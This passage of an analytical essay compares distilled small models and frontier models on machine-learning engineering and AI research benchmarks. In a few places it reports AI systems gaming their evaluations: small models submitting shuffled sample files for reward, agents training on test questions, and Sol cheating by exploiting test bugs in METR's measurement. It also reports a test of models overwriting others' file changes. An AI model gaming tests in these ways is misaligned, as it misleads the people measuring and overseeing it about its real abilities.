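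This removes the decline at the end but keeps any mistakes and repairs that came before the best solution. The student's training data can therefore include examples of the teacher recovering from errors, which a collection of finished solutions would not show. The threshold of 0.4 is lenient, since a trajectory can pass without beating the median human.

In the final stage, the model learned from its own experiments. Waiting for the end of a 12-hour run would make reinforcement learning very slow, so Du and colleagues divided each run into windows. Each window contained everything the model wrote between one experimental result and the next, and all of it received the same reward.

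| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The model's actions cause an error | −1.0 |
| No error, but nothing that the grader can score | −0.6 |
| Valid solution, no medal | −0.4, plus trend |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0, plus trend |
| Gold | 2.0, plus trend |

The trend is 0.2 if the solution beats the previous valid one, −0.2 if it is worse, and zero if it is equal or the first. Most RL methods for language models compare a reward with the average of several attempts, but this one uses it directly. An experiment that improves a solution without reaching a medal earns −0.2, so training makes the steps behind it less likely. A gold-medal solution that is worse than the previous one earns 1.8. The model therefore trains for almost exactly what MLE-bench measures, although on other competitions.

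The design of the rewards seems to matter. The starting model scored 62.1%. After training with two conventional RL methods that reward the whole run, it scored 56.1% and 60.6%, compared with 66.7% for the new method without the trend. These results have standard errors of 3 to 5.5 points, so the ranking is uncertain, but neither conventional method showed any sign of helping.

### How close MLExpert comes to frontier models

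On the 22 Lite tasks, MLExpert has the same medal rate as GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and GPT-5.5. Kimi-K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as MLExpert. The last column gives results with a general-purpose coding harness, Codex for the GPT models and Claude Code for the rest.

| Model | Gold medals | Any medal, MLExpert's harness | Any medal, general harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (untrained) | 22.7% | 37.9% | 42.4% |
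| MLExpert | 50.0% | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.1% | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 63.6% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.1% | 77.3% | 72.7% |

A score of 72.7% means 16 medals out of 22, and 77.3% means 17. With so few tasks, chance matters a great deal. If the 22 competitions were a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of one run would be

√(0.727 × 0.273 / 22) = 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points

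and the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 52% to 87%. Du and colleagues ran MLExpert three times, which averages out some luck but adds no new competitions. They report only one run for each frontier model.

Results vary from run to run, even on the same 22 tasks. MLExpert's published standard error implies that its three runs won 15, 16 and 17 medals. Other systems vary more. When Yang and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 three times in one of their harnesses, their reported spread corresponds to 12, 16 and 16 medals, so a single run could have scored 54.5% or 72.7%.

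The results are therefore compatible with a true difference of 10 points between MLExpert and any one of the frontier models. A large deficit against all of them is less likely, because the four frontier models in the table average 73.9%. MLExpert is a little further behind on stricter and looser measures. It wins gold medals on 50.0% of tasks, against their average of 56.8%, and beats the median human on 84.8%, against their 89.8%, which are differences of between one and two tasks each. The Lite tasks may be too few and too easy to separate strong models, since the four frontier models differ from one another by only one medal.

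MLExpert also had an advantage because it trained in the harness that Du and colleagues used for the test. In Claude Code, it still scored 27 points above the untrained model, compared with 35 points in its own harness, so most of the gain didn't depend on using a familiar harness. Its score in Claude Code was 7.6 points below GLM-5.3's, or 90% of GLM-5.3's score. The log-odds gap is 0.39, almost the same as the gap between DeepSeek-R1 and its 32-billion-parameter student on AIME 2024. On these figures, machine-learning engineering looks no harder to distill than competition mathematics if the student trains for it.

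Du and colleagues did not give the larger models the same practice on Kaggle competitions, so they compared a specialist with generalists, as Lyu and colleagues did with their student.

Using a smaller model also cuts the total cost proportionally less on these tasks than on a mathematics test. Running the experiments for each task takes up to 12 hours on an H200 GPU, which costs the same whichever model writes the code.

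### The teacher's own score

Du and colleagues don't report a score for MLExpert's teacher, so readers can't tell how much of the teacher's performance MLExpert kept. Their comparison includes GLM-5.3 but not GLM-5.2, which wrote 555 of the 636 trajectories. They don't report a score for Qwen3.8-Max either.

Yang and colleagues tested the teacher, GLM-5.2, on the Lite tasks. It scored 59.1% in a single run with Claude Code, and 62.1% and 66.7% with two versions of their own search program. The student scored 62.1% after imitation alone and 69.7% in Claude Code after RL. It therefore seems to have matched its teacher through imitation and surpassed it through RL.

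The hardware may have favored the student, but it probably didn't decide the result. Yang and colleagues' standard tests used an RTX 4090 limited to 12 gigabytes of memory, much less than an H200 has, yet the untrained Qwen model scored about the same in both studies, at 39.4% and 37.9%.

A student can match its teacher by imitation if it learns only from the teacher's better work. The filter removed GLM-5.2's weak runs and the ends of runs that had gotten worse, so the student's examples were better than the teacher's average. DeepSeek's filter for correct solutions worked similarly.

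Du and colleagues report no standard tests of mathematics, science, factual recall or instruction following, so it is unknown whether the training weakened MLExpert's other abilities. Training by imitation on mathematics alone made Huan and colleagues' model much worse at following instructions. A similar loss would limit MLExpert's use as a research assistant, even if it builds excellent classifiers. MLExpert's training was more varied, however, so any damage may be smaller.

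### Transfer to other research tasks

Du and colleagues also tested MLExpert on three kinds of work other than Kaggle competitions. The results are good, but they are weaker evidence of broad transfer than the paper suggests.

The first test was NatureBench Lite, ten tasks based on papers in Nature-family journals. The agent gets the paper's data and problem but not its method, and has four hours to match the published result. The score is the relative gap

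g = ± (m − m_paper) / |m_paper|

where m is the agent's result, m_paper is the published one, and the sign makes improvements positive. An agent matches the paper if g is at least 0 and surpasses it if g is above 0.1.

| Model | Papers matched | Papers surpassed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (untrained) | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MLExpert | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (main teacher) | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
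| GLM-5.3 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Kimi-K3 | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In Yang and colleagues' figures for GLM-5.2, the student matched 70% as many papers as its teacher and surpassed 71% as many. Chance could explain much of this gap. If three failures fell at random among the two models' 20 attempts, all three would be the student's about one time in ten. On MLE-bench Lite, by contrast, the student was apparently ahead.

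The 224 scientific trajectories used to train MLExpert came from tasks that Du and colleagues built from other Nature-family papers, following NatureBench's approach. The test therefore measures how well MLExpert handles new problems of a type it has practiced.

The second test is less similar to the training data. Each model had four hours to write a program that helps GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, solve AIME problems. The program could change the instructions, check answers or take a vote among several answers, using up to ten calls to GPT-4.1-nano per problem. The models developed their programs on AIME 2025, and Du and colleagues then tested the programs on problems from three other years.

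| Author of the program | Accuracy on the other years | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single question) | 20.0% | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (untrained) | 23.3% | 5.7 |
| MLExpert before RL | 38.1% | 3.5 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0% | 8.7 |
| MLExpert | 43.7% | 8.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1% | 9.4 |

MLExpert raised GPT-4.1-nano's score by 23.7 points, which is 84% of the 28.1 points that GLM-5.3 added. This comparison is fairer than the retention ratio, which is 91%, because GPT-4.1-nano scores 20% without any help. The untrained model added only 3.3 points. Most of MLExpert's advantage over the untrained model came from imitation, even though Du and colleagues describe no training tasks of this kind. This is the best evidence that the student learned something general about improving a system by experiment, but it is based on a single program from each model, and another four-hour attempt might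 have produced a much better or worse one.

In the third test, MLS-Bench-Lite, a model must improve one component of a fixed research pipeline, such as a clustering algorithm or a loss function. MLExpert raised the average score across 12 tasks from 0.322 to 0.425. It beat the untrained model on ten tasks, tied on one and did worse on one. Four tasks account for 87% of the total gain, and the improvement on a typical task was about 0.03. On one of the four, discovering causal relationships, the untrained model scored zero, so it may never have produced a working solution. Du and colleagues report no frontier model's score on this test, so the results show the student's improvement over the untrained model but not how much of a larger model's skill it has.

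### Imitation, practice and search programs

Other projects have trained small models for the same benchmark by different methods, which helps show how much a teacher contributes. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older model of similar size, by RL on 134 competitions without a teacher.

Their method, AceGRPO, saves every program the model has written, together with its result, as a possible starting point for further practice. A failed program becomes a debugging exercise, and a working one becomes an exercise in improvement. The model makes eight attempts from each starting point it practices on. To choose the next ones, the method gives each a potential:

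potential = σ × (1 − μ)

where μ is the average reward of the last eight attempts and σ their standard deviation. If all eight fail, σ is zero and so is the potential. If all eight do equally well, it is again zero. If four earn 0.2 and four earn 0.8, the potential is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the method is more likely to return to that exercise. This addresses the problem that Kim and colleagues described in mathematics, where a model learns nothing from a question on which all of its attempts fail.

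The medal rate rose from 27.3% to 51.5% after training. Standard RL reached only 34.9%, and imitating successful attempts from the AceGRPO training run reached 36.4%. Much of the improvement was in the first valid solution. The trained model produced it after 3.7 steps on average, compared with 18.5 before training, and that solution already won a medal 27.3% of the time, the same rate the original model reached after its full 12 hours.

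AceGRPO also rewards improvement over the previous solution, as MLExpert's training does. In a shorter run without this part of the reward, the medal rate fell to 19.7%, below the untrained model's.

Yang and colleagues combined a teacher model, reinforcement learning and a search program. Their model, Frontis-MA1, learned four operations: drafting a solution, improving one, debugging one, and combining two. About 97% of its 26,259 imitation examples came from GLM-4.7, an older model from Z.ai. During a test, Frontis-MA1 writes the code, while an external program selects which operation to use and which earlier solutions to apply it to. The program gives priority to solutions that score well, improved on their predecessors or use a rarely tried method.

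Max, an enhanced version of the program, runs several branches of the search in parallel within the same total computing budget. It also supplies general lessons from public competition materials, excluding any related to MLE-bench. The table shows the models' medal rates at each stage.

| Model | Untrained | After imitation | After RL | With the Max search program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLExpert | 37.9% | 62.1% | 72.7% | not tested |
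| AceGRPO's model | 27.3% | no teacher | 51.5% | not tested |
| Frontis-MA1, 35B | 39.4% | not reported | 60.6% | 71.2% |
| Frontis-MA1, 30B | 34.9% | not reported | 53.0% | 66.7% |

MLExpert is the only one of these projects to report a score after imitating a teacher and before RL. Imitation accounted for 16 of its 23 additional medals and RL for the other 7. This split might have been quite different if RL had come first, because RL started from a model that imitation had already improved.

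AceGRPO's model and the smaller Frontis-MA1 started from the same version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. AceGRPO's model reached 51.5% without a teacher, and Frontis-MA1 reached 53.0% with one. The teacher made no obvious difference to the final score, though the harnesses differ and both results vary by several points between runs. As with Mistral's models in mathematics, a high score is therefore weak evidence that a small model inherited the skill from a larger one.

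The larger Frontis-MA1 also outscored its teacher, GLM-4.7, by 60.6% to 51.5% in the same harness. The lead is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 7.7 points for each model. Without a score for imitation alone, we can't tell whether the student caught up by copying its teacher or by practice.

Search programs help large models, but they seem to help small ones more. Switching from the standard program to Max raised the scores of the two Frontis-MA1 models by 10.6 and 13.6 points, compared with 4.5 for GLM-5.2 and 6.1 for MiniMax M3, another large open model. With Max, the smaller Frontis-MA1 model and GLM-5.2 both scored 66.7%. Small models may gain more because the program handles planning and record-keeping, at which they are weaker, and provides knowledge they lack. However, the differences are within the noise, and the small models had been trained for exactly the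 operations the program uses.

Frontis-MA1's training examples came mainly from Kaggle competitions and datasets, so NatureBench Lite is a cleaner test of transfer for it than for MLExpert. With the same search program, Frontis-MA1 matched 7 of 10 papers and surpassed 3, while the untrained model matched 5 and surpassed 2. Changing the search program had a similar effect, as the untrained model had matched only 2 papers with an older program.

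In an earlier project, *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model, a Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, on nine machine-learning tasks, first by fine-tuning and then by RL. They claim it performs comparably to agents that use much larger models such as GPT-5. Yang and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, the project had released its fine-tuning code but not its RL code, evaluation code or trained model, which makes the claim hard to check.

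### What competitions leave out

Before a Kaggle competition begins, its organizers decide what is worth predicting, collect the data and make sure that the problem is solvable. A researcher has to choose among many questions, most of which lead nowhere, and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. None of the training methods above rewards this kind of choice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their system is better at improving a solution than at telling which ideas are worth pursuing.

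The organizers also choose how to measure success, which can be the hardest part of research. To find out whether a model has become more honest, for example, a researcher first needs a test that a merely cautious model would fail. MLExpert and Frontis-MA1 never have to design such a test, because a fixed formula scores everything they submit. The AIME and MLS-Bench tasks are closer to research than competitions are, because the goal is a better method, but the measure is still provided in advance.

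A model trained on a fixed measure can also learn to cheat. In early experiments with small models, Yang and colleagues found that some shuffled the contents of the sample submission file and submitted it, which earned a small reward without any machine learning. The researchers added a second language model to inspect each program before it ran and penalize such tricks. Cheating was easy to define here because it was clear what an honest solution would look like.

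Competitions give a model little practice in judging surprising results. If an agent's score on its own validation data jumps, the cause may be a good idea, a bug, or test examples that have leaked into the training data. MLE-bench eventually scores the agent against hidden answers, so an agent that believed in a leak scores badly. A researcher with a new finding has no hidden answers to check against. MLExpert's harness includes a tool for rejecting solutions whose scores look untrustworthy, so the model gets some practice. Du and colleagues don't report how often the model uses the tool or whether it rejects the right solutions.

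## Whether research skills are lost faster than benchmark scores

MLExpert came close to frontier models by training on one kind of contest. For small models without such training, the best evidence comes from OpenAI's model families, and it is mixed. The cheapest GPT-5.6 model keeps over 90% of the flagship's score on coding benchmarks, but only 17% to 74% on four tests of AI research. The next model up, at half the flagship's price, keeps nearly all of the flagship's score on most tests of both kinds.

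### What a fair test needs

A fair test gives the same two models both kinds of task, with the same harness and the same reasoning effort (how much a model thinks before it answers). The harness can affect the results. When METR ran OpenAI's o3 on the same software tasks in two harnesses, it estimated that o3 could handle tasks 94 minutes long in one and 78 minutes long in the other.

Scores also need to be well away from 0% and 100%. OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA) had 20 problems, each of which delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The best score in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is 8.33%, or fewer than two problems. A small model that scored half that would be less than one problem behind, so the test could hardly measure what it had lost.

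A matched-score test compares the small model with an older full-size model that has about the same headline scores. This helps to separate a loss of research skill from general weakness. But a newer small model may have had extra coding training, which would raise its headline scores without improving its research. It would then do worse than the older model on research tasks even if it had lost nothing in distillation.

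### GPT-5.4, mini and nano

In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini and nano, with scores for both models and GPT-5.4 at the same reasoning effort. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether it distilled the small models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation. The table gives retention ratios in parentheses.

| Test | GPT-5.4 | Mini | Nano | Log-odds gap, mini | Log-odds gap, nano |
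|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software repairs) | 57.7% | 54.4% (94%) | 52.4% (91%) | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 60.0% (80%) | 46.3% (62%) | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 93.0% | 88.0% (95%) | 82.8% (89%) | 0.59 | 1.02 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 39.8% | 28.2% (71%) | 24.3% (61%) | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| MCP Atlas (tool use) | 67.2% | 57.7% (86%) | 56.1% (83%) | 0.41 | 0.47 |
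| Toolathlon (tool use) | 54.6% | 42.9% (79%) | 35.5% (65%) | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| τ2-bench telecom (customer service) | 98.9% | 93.4% (94%) | 92.5% (94%) | 1.85 | 1.99 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 75.0% | 72.1% (96%) | 39.0% (52%) | 0.15 | 1.55 |
| MRCR, 128K–256K tokens (recall from long text) | 79.3% | 33.6% (42%) | 33.1% (42%) | 2.02 | 2.05 |

The first two rows seem to support the claim that small models lose research skills faster. Both tests involve coding, but the command-line test is closer to a research agent's usual work, and its log-odds gaps are more than five times as large.

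However, SWE-bench Pro is the unusual test here. Measured by log-odds gap, the small models trail by almost as much on GPQA Diamond, also a headline benchmark, as on Terminal-Bench, so comparing those two tests gives little sign that practical skills suffered more.

Faults in SWE-bench Pro may partly explain why its gaps are small. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of its public tasks are broken. If no model could solve a broken task, the three models would have solved 82%, 78% and 75% of the sound ones, and the gaps would grow to 0.30 and 0.45, still well below those on Terminal-Bench. The assumption is also too strong, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 must have passed some broken tasks to get the 80.3% that OpenAI has since listed for it.

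The ratio and the log-odds gap conflict most on τ2-bench, where both small models keep 94% of the flagship's score but make six to seven times as many mistakes. Neither figure is reliable when scores are this close to the maximum.

The clearest specific loss is in recall from long text. The mini model keeps 96% of the flagship's score on computer use but only 42% on MRCR, where a model has to find one of several similar passages in a very long conversation. This would hurt a research agent whose context fills up with logs and code, though finding a passage is only a small part of research.

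None of these tests measures AI research directly. The GPT-5.4 card describes three that come closer: OPQA, a 30-competition version of MLE-bench, and Monorepo-Bench, in which a model reproduces changes that engineers made to a large internal codebase. The card covers the flagship but not mini or nano.

### GPT-5.6 on tests of AI research

OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of its next model family, *GPT‑5.6*, gives research scores for small models. The family consists of Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs half as much per token as Sol; and Luna, which costs a fifth as much as Sol. The same tables include the previous flagship, GPT-5.5, which makes the matched-score test possible.

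By then OpenAI had replaced two of its older tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that models were approaching the ceiling on Monorepo-Bench and that some OPQA problems had proved unsolvable under test conditions. Four of the current tests have published scores for every model:

- **Research debugging** uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix.
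- **KernelGen** asks for a kernel, a low-level program that runs directly on an AI chip. The kernel must be correct and run faster than a baseline on OpenAI's own hardware.
- **NanoGPT** gives the model one H100 GPU and asks it to shorten the training of a small language model. The score is the share of the original training time that it saves.
- **PostTrainBench Lite** gives the model five hours on one H100 to improve a small open model on a benchmark such as AIME 2025.

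The last score compares the agent's work with that of the open model's own developers:

score = (S_trial − S_base) / (S_instruct − S_base), limited to between 0 and 1

S_base is the untrained model's result on the benchmark, S_trial is its result after the agent has trained it, and S_instruct is the result of a finished reference version. If the untrained model gets 20% and the finished one gets 70%, an agent that trains the model to 45% scores 0.5. A trial in which the agent cheats, for example by training on the test questions, scores zero.

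| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | GPT-5.5 | Luna as share of Sol | Luna as share of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.6% | 63.4% | 62.7% | 59.4% | 97% | 106% |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 72.7% | 69.6% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 92% | 100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.8% | 87.4% | 84.7% | 85.6% | 95% | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.6% | 92.9% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 98% | 99% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 83.0% | 68.3% | 58.5% | 72.5% | 70% | 81% |
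| Research debugging | 68.3% | 67.8% | 50.8% | 50.0% | 74% | 102% |
| KernelGen | 61.1% | 49.2% | 22.4% | 29.3% | 37% | 76% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 50.3% | 51.5% | 29.6% | 38.8% | 59% | 76% |
| NanoGPT | 9.7% | 14.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 17% | 63% |

Luna falls much further behind Sol on the research tests than on the coding tests. On research debugging, Luna trails Sol by 0.74 in log-odds, compared with 0.08 to 0.36 on the three coding tests, so difficulty alone doesn't explain that result. NanoGPT and PostTrainBench scores are amounts of improvement with a true zero rather than success rates, so ratios are a better way to compare them. Luna saved about a sixth as much training time as Sol.

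Luna's results against GPT-5.5 are more mixed. The two models score almost the same on the first four tests and on research debugging, but Luna is a quarter behind on KernelGen and PostTrainBench, and further behind on NanoGPT. So Luna's coding scores predict how well it finds bugs but overstate how well it makes kernels faster or trains other models.

These differences are not very reliable. PostTrainBench Lite has only 12 combinations of model and benchmark, so changing one from complete failure to complete success would move the average by 8 points, almost the whole gap between Luna and GPT-5.5. On NanoGPT, both models score near the bottom of the scale. If the original training run took an hour, Luna would save one minute and GPT-5.5 about a minute and a half, while the best human solution would save 43 minutes.

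OpenAI also combines its research tests into an "RSI Index", short for recursive self-improvement, on which Luna scores 41.9% and GPT-5.5, the older flagship, scores 41.7%. A plain average of the four tests in the table would be 26% for Luna and 30% for GPT-5.5, so the index must weight the tests unequally or include others. Luna is level with GPT-5.5 in AI research by the index and somewhat behind it by the plain average.

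A bigger problem for the claim is that Luna also trails GPT-5.5 in mathematics. It scores 58.5% against 72.5% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and 78.6% against 85.3% on the three easier tiers. The two models match only when compared on coding and GPQA. Anyone who compared them on FrontierMath would have expected Luna to do worse at research too, and would have had no reason to suspect that it had lost research skills in particular.

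### Terra and the effect of training

Terra is a counterexample to the idea that cheaper models lose research skills first. It scores within a few points of GPT-5.5 on all five of the headline tests above, sometimes ahead and sometimes behind. On the research tests it is far ahead, scoring 67.8% against 50.0% on debugging and 49.2% against 29.3% on KernelGen. This smaller family member therefore has more research skill than expected from its headline scores, by the matched-score test.

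Terra also scores about as well as Sol on debugging and PostTrainBench, and higher on NanoGPT, but it keeps only 81% of Sol's score on KernelGen. The NanoGPT result probably doesn't mean that Terra is better than Sol at speeding up training. According to the system card, models at high reasoning effort sometimes optimize too narrowly against the PostTrainBench evaluation, which lowers their scores. Something similar could have happened to Sol on NanoGPT, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

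The most likely explanation is that the GPT-5.6 generation had more training for this kind of work than GPT-5.5 did, and that Terra had the capacity to benefit from most of it while Luna did not. This is a guess, since OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes or training details. But it fits both comparisons better than a rule that research skill is always lost first, and it resembles what happened with MLExpert, whose scores on Kaggle tasks depended heavily on what it had practiced.

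It is also unknown whether OpenAI distilled Terra or Luna. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI gave Sol a brief prompt, and Sol found training configurations, selected GPUs and ran the post-training script for Luna. This does not show that Sol was Luna's teacher, because Luna may not have been trained on any text that Sol wrote.

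One of OpenAI's safety tests checks whether a model overwrites other people's changes in the files it is working on, which would matter in a shared research codebase. Luna avoided overwriting them 73% of the time, compared with 83% for Sol and 88% for GPT-5.5. Luna both preserved the changes and completed the task correctly 32% of the time, compared with 44% for each of the larger models. Luna's coding scores don't reflect this weakness. Part of the gap with GPT-5.5 may come from a change in training, because OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious instructions with GPT-5.6, but Luna is also well behind Sol.

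The next generation of small models did not improve on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new flagship, Astra, scored 78.05% on research debugging, or 32 of the 41 bugs. GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than the earlier Luna on debugging and about the same on KernelGen. If the earlier Luna's score is still close to the 50.8% that OpenAI published in July, GPT-6 Luna scored less than two-thirds as high as Astra on debugging. But Astra is a tier above Sol, so this comparison spans a wider range of models than the one between Luna and Sol.

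### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time, puts models on a scale that is easier to picture. METR estimates it by fitting a logistic curve to a model's results on tasks of many lengths:

P(success) = σ( β · (log₂ h − log₂ t) )

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If two models have the same β, the log-odds gap between them is β · log₂(h₁/h₂) at every task length, so the ratio of horizons is a good way to compare a small model with a large one. For example, a model with half the horizon of another has log-odds of success lower by β. The tasks come from research and software engineering, so they are closer to AI research than GPQA is, though most don't involve training models.

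OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini look ideal for the matched-score test because their scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index are nearly equal, at 147.1 and 146.5. If small models lost the skills for long technical tasks first, o4-mini should have a clearly shorter time horizon than o3.

The two horizons are comparable only if they come from the same edition of METR's data. METR first estimated o3's horizon at 94 minutes (95% confidence interval 48 to 165). After METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and changed its harness, its estimate for the same model rose to 121 minutes (74 to 201). Taking one horizon from each edition could therefore create or hide a difference of 29%. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for the new edition, and its side-by-side comparison of the two editions includes o3 but not o4-mini.

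Even two horizons from the same edition might not settle the question, because the upper end of o3's interval is 2.7 times the lower end. The ratio of two models' horizons is less uncertain, since both models attempt the same tasks and an unlucky selection would affect both, but only a large difference would be detectable.

The time horizon doesn't give a reliable comparison of Sol and Luna either, because METR did not consider its measurement of Sol robust. METR found that Sol cheated unusually often, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies.

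### Whether extra attempts make up the difference

A weaker model could make up for lower reliability with more attempts. One Sol attempt costs as much as five Luna attempts if both models write the same amount.

Suppose that a large model solves a certain research task 70% of the time and a small one 40%, and that attempts are independent. If a reliable checker picks out any correct solution, the small model's chance of success in five attempts is

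1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

That clearly beats a single attempt by the large model at the same price. Writing a kernel is a good example of such a task, because anyone can run the kernel, check its output against the right answer and time it.

Without a checker, the small model has no way to choose among its five solutions. A random pick will be right 40% of the time. Majority voting can do worse. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new training method helps, at least three of the five attempts will be right only 32% of the time.

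Many research tasks fall in between. Suppose the checker approves every correct solution and also a fifth of the wrong ones. An approved solution is then correct with probability

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 77%

The small model's success rate can't rise above 77%, however many attempts it makes. That is still higher than the large model's success rate with one attempt, but a few more mistakes by the checker would erase the advantage.

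Attempts are also less independent in practice than in this example. A model that averages 40% might solve half of its tasks 80% of the time and never solve the other half. With a perfect checker, five attempts would raise its score to 50%, and it would stay there even after a hundred attempts.

Using a cheaper model doesn't reduce the cost of running experiments. If each attempt uses $10 of GPU time, plus $10 of tokens for the large model or $2 for the small one, then $60 buys three attempts with the large model or five with the small one. With a perfect checker and independent attempts, the large model succeeds 97% of the time and the small one 92%, so the small model's lower price no longer gives it an advantage.

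A small model can also use the compute it saves to reason at greater length. Boizard and colleagues compared their distilled students at equal inference compute, the total calculation needed to produce the answers. Students that reasoned at length wrote 7 to 15 times as much as students of the same size that gave short answers. On multiple-choice programming questions, a 3-billion-parameter student needed ten times as much compute to match a 7-billion-parameter one that answered briefly. On open-ended questions, students with 7 billion parameters or more that reasoned at length did at least as well as a larger student that gave short answers using the same compute.

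Small students wasted much of the extra compute. Their reasoning was up to twice as long when the answer was wrong as when it was right, and often explored dead ends or restated the problem. Boizard and colleagues tried stopping long answers early, but accuracy fell as much as compute did.

OpenAI's "ultra" setting, which runs four agents in parallel on a task, gives a rough idea of how much extra agents can help. It raised Sol's score from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench, from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a cybersecurity test. If Luna gained as much in log-odds, it would match a single Sol agent on Terminal-Bench, but would close only about a third of its gap with Sol on BrowseComp and a sixth on SEC-Bench Pro. OpenAI reports ultra scores only for Sol, so outsiders can't check whether Luna would gain more or less.

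The closest measurement for AI research comes from *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on 36 long tasks, such as improving a model or speeding up a program, with 2 to 12 hours for each. Every model tried every task three times in the same harness, and a program scored each result from 0 to 1. The weakest model's average score was 0.237 below the strongest model's, but the gap shrank to 0.122 when only the best of the three attempts counted.

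Li and colleagues report costs that allow a comparison at similar or lower spending. These costs cover the models' tokens but not the computing for the experiments.

| Model and attempts | Cost per task | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | $89.9 | 0.739 |
| GPT-5.5, best of three | $49.5 | 0.772 |
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | $16.5 | 0.663 |
| LongCat-2.0, best of three | $11.7 | at least 0.668 |

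Three attempts by GPT-5.5 beat one by Opus 4.7 at little more than half the cost. LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, did at least as well with three attempts as GPT-5.5 did with one, and cost less. The lowest best-of-three score among the seven models was 0.668. Choosing the best attempt was easy because a program measured the results. The experiment shows that extra attempts can substitute for a stronger model, but all seven were frontier models, so it doesn't show whether this holds for a model as small as Luna.

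Extra attempts also didn't narrow the gap where the models differed most. On the four tasks that involved writing fast code for Nvidia GPUs, the gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.403 on average and 0.414 with the best of three attempts. Even the weaker models' best attempts fell far short, so unreliability alone doesn't explain the gap. KernelGen tests the same kind of work, and Luna keeps 37% of Sol's score there. Kernels are easy to check, so if five attempts by Luna on KernelGen still don't match one by Sol, Luna lacks the ability to find a fast solution at all.
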